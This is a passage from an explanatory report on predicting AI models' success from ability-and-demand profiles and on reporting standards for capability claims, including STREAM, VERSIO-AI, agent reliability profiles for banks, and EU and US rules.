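On familiar tasks, predictions based on the demand levels distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than the trained Llama's did. But once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training the program for one model took four seconds, compared with 300 hours for Llama. The program's probabilities were also more accurate, differing from the true success rate by an average of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 4 and 12 for Llama's.

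The advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks comes mostly from older, non-reasoning models. For GPT-4o, predictions from the demand levels had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.74 for the trained Llama. For the six reasoning models, the simple averages were 0.70 and 0.68, and for o1 the two methods were nearly equal. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the results for reasoning models are probably the better guide to how ADeLe would perform today.

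Part of the success on familiar tasks has little to do with mental abilities. A program that used only volume, atypicality and unguessability still had an AUC of 0.74. This suggests that much of what makes benchmark questions hard is their length, novelty and answer format.

According to Microsoft's summary, the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be an AUC rather than an accuracy rate, since the 2025 paper reports an AUC for GPT-4o of 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on unfamiliar ones.

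### A model of ability and demand

Employers would like such predictions about work tasks rather than exam questions. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) adapted the method for this purpose. Three of its five authors had also worked on ADeLe.

The researchers started with a different list of 18 abilities, which are more basic than professional skills and include planning, language, keeping track of objects and several kinds of memory. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated the demands of 19,576 questions from 22 benchmarks. Removing questions with invalid ratings left 19,535. The two models' ratings hardly agreed on attention and prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both. The demands for many of the other 16 abilities rose and fell together from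 question to question, which makes it hard to tell which ability caused a failure. The researchers merged those abilities into groups, which left eight dimensions.

For each dimension k that a question needs, the model compares the AI system's ability c with the demand level d:

m_k = c_k − d_k.

A margin is positive if the system has more ability than the task requires and negative if it has less. The model combines the margins into one number, adds a constant α (the intercept), and converts the total into a chance of success with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

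The prediction depends heavily on how the margins combine. Suppose that a system has to write a delivery schedule, with a margin of +2 on language and −1 on planning, and that α is 0. If strengths compensate for weaknesses, the relevant number is the average margin, 0.5, and the chance of success is σ(0.5) = 62%. If the weakest ability decides the outcome, the number is −1 and the chance is σ(−1) = 27%. Prunty and colleagues use a rule between these extremes,

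z = α − ln[(1/K) Σ e^(−m_k)],

where K is the number of dimensions the task needs. For the schedule, z is −0.36 and the chance is 41%.

The choice of rule matters even more to a company that wants to improve the result:

| Change to the system or the task | Average | Rule in between | Weakest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (+2 and −1) | 62% | 41% | 27% |
| Better at language (+4 and −1) | 82% | 42% | 27% |
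| Better at planning (+2 and +1) | 82% | 80% | 73% |
| A person does the planning (+2 only) | 88% | 88% | 88% |

If strengths compensate for weaknesses, the company could buy whichever system has the highest overall scores. Under the other two rules, paying for better language ability would waste money, and the company should look for a better planner or leave the planning to an employee. The same question matters to safety evaluators, because if the weakest ability determines whether a model can carry out an attack, a small improvement in that ability could make a harmless model dangerous.

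Real answers provide some evidence about which rule is right. In the supplement to the Nature paper, Zhou and colleagues calculated a chance of success for each dimension and combined the chances in three ways. An ordinary average had an AUC of 0.741, and a geometric mean, which a single low value pulls down much further, had 0.738. A rule between the two did best, with 0.757. These differences are small, and the comparison did not include a rule that uses only the weakest ability. The right rule probably also varies between tasks. A planner can make up for a poor memory by taking notes, but a good sense of direction doesn't help a driver who can't steer.

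### The recovery test

Nobody knows an AI system's true abilities, so Prunty and colleagues checked their method on 20 invented systems with known abilities. They simulated the systems' answers to the whole battery, then tried to work out the abilities from the answers alone.

With the averaging rule, the true and estimated abilities had an average correlation of 0.79, but only 0.61 for the worst dimension. Correlations were lowest for abilities that almost every question needs, because the answers rarely show the effect of one such ability alone. A rule between averaging and the weakest-ability rule raised the average to 0.84 and the worst to 0.76. A version closer to the weakest-ability rule had a slightly higher average but did less well on the worst dimension, so the researchers chose the intermediate rule.

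Prunty and colleagues therefore chose the rule that made abilities easiest to estimate, which may not be the one real systems follow. The simulated systems also followed whatever rule the analysis assumed. As the researchers acknowledge, the test shows only that the calculation works if its assumptions are true.

The test exposed a problem with the intercept. Adding one point to all of a system's abilities and subtracting one from its intercept leaves every prediction unchanged, so the two cannot be separated using the answers alone. When each invented system had its own intercept, the method recovered the shape of the profiles well but not their overall height (correlation 0.12). With one intercept for all 20 systems, the correlation for height rose to 0.98. The real profiles also use a shared intercept, so they are less independent of other systems than ADeLe's scores.

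### Six profiles

The researchers profiled three Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini). The table gives averages over the six.

| Dimension | Questions that need it | Correct answers to those | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 99% | 59% | 5.6 |
| Social cognition | 42% | 65% | 4.1 |
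| Language | 100% | 59% | 4.0 |
| Information integration and control | 100% | 59% | 3.7 |
| Episodic memory | 50% | 56% | 3.2 |
| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 57% | 2.0 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 57% | 1.2 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 46% | 0.3 |

All six profiles were similar, with the highest scores in knowledge, language and social understanding and the lowest in reasoning about actions and objects. The best models differed from the rest mainly in planning and control. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning, and the next best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 2.37.

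The abilities in the last column differ far more than the success rates they come from. The systems answered 59% of the questions that need semantic memory and 57% of those that need instrumental reasoning. These rates are close because the questions are mostly the same. The gap between 5.6 and 1.2 comes from how success varied with demand level and from the rule for combining margins. With another rule, the profile might look quite different. The score of 5.6 is also higher than any demand in the battery, which has no questions at level 5 on any of the merged dimensions and few at level 4.

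### Weights from employees

The researchers asked employees which abilities mattered most. Rating workplace tasks with the same rubrics as the questions would have been ideal, but it would have required either a large collection of real tasks or a great deal of employees' time. The researchers collected 539 responses, 125 from staff at participating companies and 414 from people recruited online, and kept 410 after quality checks.

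Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 that included checking, researching and building rapport. For each activity, the employee then designed a "robot helper" by picking five abilities and dividing 100 points among them. The two groups of respondents gave similar answers. Planning, language and three kinds of memory received the most points for almost every activity. The remaining points went to abilities that suited the particular activity, such as social understanding for work with clients.

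A system's suitability for an activity is a weighted average of its abilities:

log S = Σ w_k c_k,

where w_k is the share of points that ability k received. If an activity put half its weight on planning and half on information control, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score (4.25 + 4.90)/2, or about 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash (2.37 + 5.06)/2, or about 3.7.

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash was nearly always second. The other four systems were close together, with GPT-4o mini the best of them at building rapport. When the researchers varied how far strengths could compensate for weaknesses in the average, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost its lead only on administrative work, and only at the most extreme setting. The researchers also multiplied each activity's suitability by its importance to find the best activities to use AI for, and researching, administration and data analysis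 scored highest. For one anonymous company, based on 35 of its employees, the most promising activities were communicating and researching.

### What a suitability score can support

The employees said how much an ability matters, not how much of it the work requires, so a suitability of 4.6 can't be read as a chance of success. For example, language matters a great deal to both a receptionist and a treaty negotiator, but the negotiator needs far greater language ability. Even the best of six systems may still be too weak for the job, as Epoch found with its own staff's work.

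The scores are safer for choosing between systems than between activities. Prunty and colleagues do not assume that level 4 on one scale is as demanding as level 4 on another. If they had numbered the planning scale one point higher throughout, every system's planning score would be one point higher. An activity with half its weight on planning would gain 0.5 for all six systems, and an activity that needs no planning would gain nothing. The order of the systems within each activity would stay the same, but the order of the activities could change. The advice to start with research and administration therefore depends partly on how the researchers numbered their scales.

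However, the profiles added little to the choice of system in this study. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the highest average ability, so a buyer using only an overall score would have made the same choice for every activity.

Employees may also overlook abilities they use without noticing. Few gave points to object permanence, which lets a person remember that a box is still behind a closed door. Object permanence was the systems' weakest ability, so the scores may be too high for work that depends on it. An AI system also may not need the same abilities as a person. Programmers rely on planning and practised routines, while an AI system might produce the same code by recognising patterns.

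### Raters, hard questions and agents

Both methods depend on AI models to rate the questions, and GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models that ADeLe tested. It might have rated a question as easy because it found the question easy. The supplement to the Nature paper reports little sign of this. On average, GPT-4o's disagreements with the human raters were almost uncorrelated with its wrong answers, though the correlations for single dimensions ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. Using DeepSeek-V3 as the rater instead hardly changed the predictions, and even the far smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave an AUC of 0.80 on familiar tasks. The ratings seem good enough to predict with, but it is harder to establish whether they measure the abilities they are named after, as the near-total disagreement over attention in the workplace study suggests.

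ADeLe has few hard questions, and they are unevenly spread across abilities. After Zhou and colleagues removed questions dominated by other demands, 1,390 questions remained at level 5 for applied sciences but only 13 for understanding other minds. o1 answered 84% of the whole battery correctly, and current models are much stronger, so ADeLe needs harder questions to assess them well. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, from 5 to 10, for questions that now receive the top rating, which would keep existing scores comparable with new ones.

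The workplace profiles describe models without tools, but companies increasingly use agents. Software that records where everything is can make up for poor object permanence, and a list of available actions can make planning easier. A model's profile may therefore understate what an agent built on it can do. The test batteries also consist mainly of text and include few tests of long projects or tool use.

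### How many abilities are needed?

Fewer than eighteen dimensions may be enough to describe a model's abilities. If models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in law, coding and everything else, one number per model will reproduce most of their scores. Researchers look for such patterns with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds the smallest set of hidden factors behind many correlated results. The ADeLe Team cites three attempts to find them. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and other researchers found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. David Ilić found one general factor. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI used a related method and found two.

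The ADeLe Team replies that these numbers describe the models and tests in each study, not the structure of AI ability in general. Factor analysis works from differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that every model has or that every model lacks. Psychologists have less trouble with this because human abilities change slowly, while a new generation of AI models arrives every few months. The team also considers the tests too narrow, since Burnham's were mostly about reasoning and mathematics. It adds that saying models have one to three abilities is inconsistent with saying their abilities are jagged.

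In the workplace study, all six systems were poor at keeping track of objects. A factor analysis of their scores could easily have missed this shared weakness, but a warehouse manager would want to know about it. The study also supports the rival view, because the profiles were so alike that one overall score was enough to choose the best system. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a few factors may be enough to rank models, but a user cannot predict from a ranking which questions a given model will get wrong.

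Even for that purpose, ADeLe's results do not show that all 18 dimensions are necessary. Using only six of its 19 numbers lowered the AUC from 0.84 to 0.81 on familiar tasks and from 0.75 to 0.74 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. That one rating had an AUC of about 0.70 on unfamiliar benchmarks, and for two of the DeepSeek reasoning models it predicted slightly better than the full set of demands.

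The best argument for a long list is that the useful dimensions vary between model families. The demand for logical reasoning was the second most useful dimension for predicting the performance of Llama models but was not in the top ten for DeepSeek models. Cutting the list to suit one family could therefore remove a dimension that matters for another. A long list also gives a reason for a failure, which a difficulty rating cannot do. A company that knows its assistant failed because of planning can change the task instead of having to look for a better model.

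### Testing the predictions at work

Neither study tested its predictions in a deployment. ADeLe predicted answers to benchmark questions, most of them short and all with a known solution. Prunty and colleagues did not check whether the systems they rated as suitable did better at the 18 activities. They describe their scores as a way to choose what to pilot, and say the method still needs validation against results from real use.

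A company could run such a test fairly cheaply. It would rate the demands of a few hundred past tasks and record the system's predicted chance of success on each. Then it would give the system the tasks and have its usual reviewers judge the results. It should also record a simple difficulty rating for each task, to check whether the longer list of demands improves predictions enough to justify the extra work. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index would make another good test, since the time a person needs for a project does not predict whether a model will succeed at it.

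Until someone does this, the method is better suited to separating promising tasks from hopeless ones than to deciding when to stop checking. The accounts office should check its invoices whenever the error rate is above 2.5%. On unfamiliar benchmarks, ADeLe's predictions differed from the true success rate by almost 4 percentage points on average, so the office could not rely on them to determine whether its error rate was above that threshold.

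## Reporting standards for capability claims

Companies can learn a lot by testing a system on their own past tasks, but most buyers, researchers and officials have to rely on what others have written about it. A reporting standard lists the facts a writer must give so that readers can judge a claim.

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a model and gives its intended uses, test conditions, results and limitations. They asked developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) calls model cards the most widely adopted format of this kind. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview is a much longer document derived from this format. But developers still decide how much detail to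 include, and several newer proposals try to specify what readers need.

### Stanford's three-step check

The guide for policymakers from Stanford HAI starts with the claim instead of the test. The reader first decides whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or an abstract quality, such as intelligence. The next step is to state the claim in full. Finally, the reader checks whether the evidence supports it, using five kinds of validity:

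| Validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? |
| Criterion | Do its results agree with an established standard? |
| Construct | Does it measure the quality it is meant to measure? |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? |
| Consequential | Does the test take account of what happens when people act on its results? |

The guide applies this check to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% correctly. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences. To claim that it can answer specialised questions across the sciences, a developer would also need to test it in other fields, such as medicine, and on questions without answer options. A high score gives little support to the claim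 that the model has general graduate-level reasoning, because GPQA contains no logic puzzles or philosophical arguments and nobody has shown that scores on it correlate with results in real graduate exams.

A developer can often fix such a mismatch just by making the narrower claim. But the procedure has no pass mark, and Stanford HAI describes its own ratings of GPQA as subjective, so two careful readers might disagree about the middle claim. The procedure also works only if the developer has disclosed enough about the test.

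### STREAM

STREAM, short for "a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", sets out what to disclose about tests of dangerous abilities. The first version, from August 2025, covers benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report gets one point, half a point or nothing for each.

| Group | Examples of what a report must state |
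|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger in question; which scores would show that the ability is present or absent; a sample question |
| Construction and grading | The number and format of questions; who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version; active safeguards; how testers tried to get the best results |
| Performance | The average or highest score; its uncertainty; the number of runs |
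| Comparison | How people scored and who they were, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion; what evidence would have changed it; any notable disagreements |

The requirement to say what a score would mean is especially useful because a developer that has published a threshold in advance can't easily explain away an unwelcome result. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer commits in advance to treating a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, as strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. The reasoning is that a multiple-choice test is much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that fails the test would probably fail at the real work. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence of the skill and would call for more tests.

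STREAM grades only the reporting, not the test or the model. A report could get full marks while describing a poor test of a dangerous model, but it would give readers the details they need to see that the test was poor.

### How three model reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or the results that would have overturned its conclusions.

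The reports did worse on individual tests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer to each question. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement, so a reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. The report did mention the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, but OpenAI could have warned that the format might make the models look equal.

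Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests, so the comparison on that test favors Gemini.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so these scores show developers' habits rather than their compliance with it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti also helped write the standard, though they invited the companies to challenge their judgements. They chose reports among the most detailed of the time, so the average report was probably worse. Their impression is that reporting has since become more detailed.

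### VERSIO-AI

VERSIO-AI is a checklist for academic papers that test AI models. It comes from *Frontier Lag*, the audit that found papers testing models well behind the best available, and has 13 items:

| Subject | Items |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version; provider and means of access; dates of testing |
| Context | Reason for choosing this tier of model; kind of AI the conclusions are about; what the model was compared with |
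| Configuration | Reasoning mode; reasoning budget; tools; scaffold; prompts |
| Interpretation | Sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusion matches the evidence |

Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject a paper without review if it omits any of three items: the exact model version, the kind of AI that the conclusions are about, and the reasoning mode, if there is one. Including all three would add about two sentences to a typical paper. Requiring papers to state the kind of AI that their conclusions are about would stop them from presenting results from a small model such as GPT-5.4-mini as the limit of what AI can do.

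The separate specification for VERSIO-AI has a different rule, under which journals would reject papers that omit the version or the test date. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not reconciled the two rules. The date seems worth including, since readers need it to work out which model a name like "ChatGPT" referred to.

Few papers would currently satisfy the full list. Only 1.18% of 3,052 full texts disclosed every configuration detail that the audit looked for and that applied to their model. The share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026, but none of the 705 papers on education or the 84 on law disclosed them all. VERSIO-AI is still a proposal, and its creators have asked for public comments.

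### A reliability profile for financial agents

A bank that uses an AI agent needs to know what the agent is allowed to do and what will stop it if something goes wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) proposes a standard document for recording this information. Each profile states that one deployed agent works reliably within its operating boundary, which has four parts. The table shows these parts for an invented loan agent.

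| Part of the boundary | Loan agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy tier, from T0 (takes no actions) to T4 (acts without approval) | T2: a person approves every material action |
| Operational design domain | Personal loan applications in one country |
| Permitted and prohibited actions | May read credit records and fill in applications; may not move money |
| Control envelope | Read-only access to credit records, an approval screen and a log of every action |

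The profile also has floors, which are minimum conditions the agent either passes or fails. If the loan agent can move money, it fails a floor and gets no profile, even if it processes 99% of applications correctly.

Every profile has an expiry date and a list of changes that void it sooner. The list usually includes a new domain, a more consequential type of action, the loss of an important control, and any change to the model or its scaffold that could alter the tested behaviour. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have used the same description for both versions of Mythos Preview.

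The evidence behind a profile can have three levels. At Level 1 the bank compiles its own documents and settings without running any tests. At Level 2 it tests the agent itself, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs the tests. Each part of the boundary gets its own level, and the headline level is the lowest of the four:

L = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C).

A profile's overall level is its lowest level, so a profile with levels 3, 3, 2 and 1 is a Level 1 profile. This prevents a vendor from advertising independent tests of one part as if they covered everything.

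The draft also treats human approval as something to measure. If the log shows that staff approve almost everything without thought, the agent counts as T3, regardless of the bank's policy. Testers can insert harmless but incorrect proposals and record what share the reviewers catch. The accounts office would need to measure the same share for its clerks.

A profile describes one bank's deployment, so another bank deciding whether to buy the same agent cannot rely on it if it would give the agent more access. Profiles are comparable between institutions only if the agents also take a shared test. Hsu and colleagues leave the choice of controls to each bank and its regulators. US bank regulators offer little guidance on that choice, since in April 2026 they left generative AI and agents out of their guidance on managing model risk.

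### Legal duties in the EU and California

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Signatories to the transparency chapter fill in a standard form about each model and keep it up to date for regulators and for companies that build on the model.

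The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Before releasing one, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report on how it tested the model and elicited its abilities and, where applicable, how the model's scores compare with people's. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Regulators therefore receive some of the details that Reed and colleagues could not find in public reports, though the public still receives at most a summary.

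California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part when they release a new frontier model. Developers may withhold trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, but must describe what they withheld and why, as far as they safely can. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

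California's law does not require confidence intervals, human comparisons or a description of elicitation, so a summary could comply and still do badly on STREAM. Neither the code nor the California law focuses mainly on everyday claims such as "expert level in law". For those, customers depend largely on consumer law, which regulators have used against several companies that made false or unsupported claims.

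The EU is also developing technical standards under the AI Act. A company that follows an officially cited standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that these standards should require every statement of performance to include its uncertainty and the conditions under which it holds. They don't think a general standard can set one acceptable error rate, because a rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

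### NIST's guidance and the August deadline

Early in 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued draft voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance is meant to make test results more valid, transparent and reproducible, and was open for public comment until 31 March. In the draft, NIST asks evaluators to define what they want to find out before they choose a benchmark. In its comments, Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability a main objective as well, arguing that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

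NIST AI 800-3, a companion document, analyses the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks using generalised linear mixed models. This statistical method can account for differences in difficulty between questions, and in many cases it estimates uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. A buyer comparing two close scores would benefit from such an estimate, but only if the developer publishes it.

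NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published advice on automated tests in July. The advice doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still describe a good score on law questions as expertise in law.

Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported on 8 July that the US government had given federal agencies until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking the hacking ability of the most advanced models. Existing tests were by then too easy. The co-founder of one security company said its agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Secrecy may keep the new tests out of training data, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to establish whether the agencies met the deadline, let alone whether the tests are sound.

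NIST has since launched a separate programme, AITE, which tests models on data they cannot have seen. It begins with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, so it does not replace the hacking tests.

### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 pieces of information they could disclose, from the sources of their training data to their policies on misuse. The average score was 58 across 14 developers in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). It was about 40 across 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that transparency had deteriorated.

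The two averages are not directly comparable. Of the 100 items in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Some had become stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", while the new rules required a list of the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for. The group of companies also changed, and only seven of the 13 prepared their own reports in 2025, compared with all 14 in 2024. *Frontier Lag* cites the fall as a sign that reporting has not kept up with AI, but the averages alone cannot establish that.

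Some evidence of a decline is stronger. Six companies that appeared in both years lost between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 points (Mistral), so the change in which companies were included cannot explain the whole decline, although stricter items might. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training, which is a real decline in disclosure.

Only four of the 100 items deal directly with capabilities, so the total is a poor measure of whether a company's capability claims are sound. On those four items, companies commonly published test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, although such overlap was one reason OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified.

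IBM scored 95, which shows that a commercial company can disclose nearly everything on the list. Companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher than others, mainly because they gave more information about how people may use their models, but they may already have been more open before they signed. Scores also depend on effort, since companies could clarify or add information after seeing their first score, and this raised the average by almost 10 points.

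### Rewriting "expert level in law"

STREAM, VERSIO-AI and the agent profile require different facts because they serve different readers.

| Must the writer give ... | STREAM | VERSIO-AI | Agent profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| the exact version? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the configuration? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a human comparison? | Yes, or a reason for leaving it out | Only whether there is a comparison, and with what | No |
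| the uncertainty? | Yes | Only the number of runs | No set format |
| an expiry date? | No | No, but a test date | Yes |

A good claim can combine them. Suppose that a vendor says of an invented product, Lexa, that "the model performs at expert level in law". With equally invented results, the vendor could write:

> In tests from 3 to 14 August 2026, Lexa 2.1 correctly answered 164 of 200 questions about commercial leases in England (82%, ±5 points). Its reasoning mode was on, and it had one attempt per question, a search tool for the leases and statutes we supplied, and no web access. Twenty solicitors with at least five years' experience of property law answered ten questions each using the same documents and got 158 right (79%). The 3-point difference has a margin of error of 7 points. On the 25 questions about recent changes in the law, Lexa got 11 right and the solicitors got 20. These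 results expire after 28 February 2027, or earlier if the model, its search tool or the relevant law changes.

If Lexa alone was right on 26 questions and the solicitors alone on 20, the method for comparing two coding models on the same tasks gives a margin of error of 7 points. Lexa could be anywhere from about 4 points worse than the solicitors to 10 points better. It is therefore fair to describe Lexa as "about as good as these solicitors on these questions", but not as "better than lawyers".

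The known failure is probably the most useful part. Lexa got only 44% of the questions about recent changes right, compared with 87% of the other 175. A law firm could give questions about recent changes to a person and let Lexa draft answers to the rest.

The expiry date applies to decisions based on the result. A firm that still relies on these scores two years later may be using a different version of the product, and the law may have changed. The six-month period is a judgement, and a vendor that updates its product every month should choose a shorter one.

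Even this claim does not cover other areas of law or show whether a client would accept a full memo. It also does not show how reliable Lexa is, because Lexa answered each question only once.

### Objections

Reporting takes time, and one of the companies that declined to take part in the transparency index said its team was too busy. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a developer can meet many of STREAM's criteria in a few sentences and that a template may even save time. Their argument is convincing for facts the developer already has, such as the model version, but a new human comparison is much more expensive. If each of the 200 lease questions takes a solicitor an hour at $200, the solicitors' answers alone cost $40,000. A large developer can afford this, but a small vendor might not. STREAM allows a developer to explain why it has no human comparison, and Hsu and colleagues suggest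 cheap profiles for low-risk agents and independent tests for riskier ones. It makes sense to spend more on evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

Developers also worry that details of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon, or that a published question will end up in training data. STREAM lets them black out the dangerous parts of a sample question, and publishing one question does little to contaminate a whole test. If details are too sensitive to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it has seen them. This is a reasonable compromise, but readers must trust that body, which needs enough expertise and access to find faults.

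Checklists can also encourage box-ticking. The transparency index, for example, used to give points for vague descriptions. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking specific questions, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key. Specific questions make empty answers easier to spot, but a developer can still describe a weak test in full detail. The agent profile offers more protection at Levels 2 and 3, where somebody has to test the agent and failing a floor blocks the profile.

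The hardest problem is that many people read only the headline. In the driving study, accurate safety information did not stop the "AutonoDrive" group from overestimating the car. A careful methods section may also fail to correct the impression of someone who has already read "expert level in law". Doctors and officials often read only the abstract, so they could miss the two extra sentences that VERSIO-AI would put in the methods section.

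Writers can put the most important limits in the sentence that people will repeat. For Lexa, that sentence could be "In August 2026, Lexa 2.1 matched property solicitors on 200 lease questions but did poorly on recent changes in the law." This is less exciting than the original, and a vendor whose competitors all claim "expert level" may lose sales by using it. A buyer can reduce that disadvantage by asking every vendor for the same facts before comparing products.
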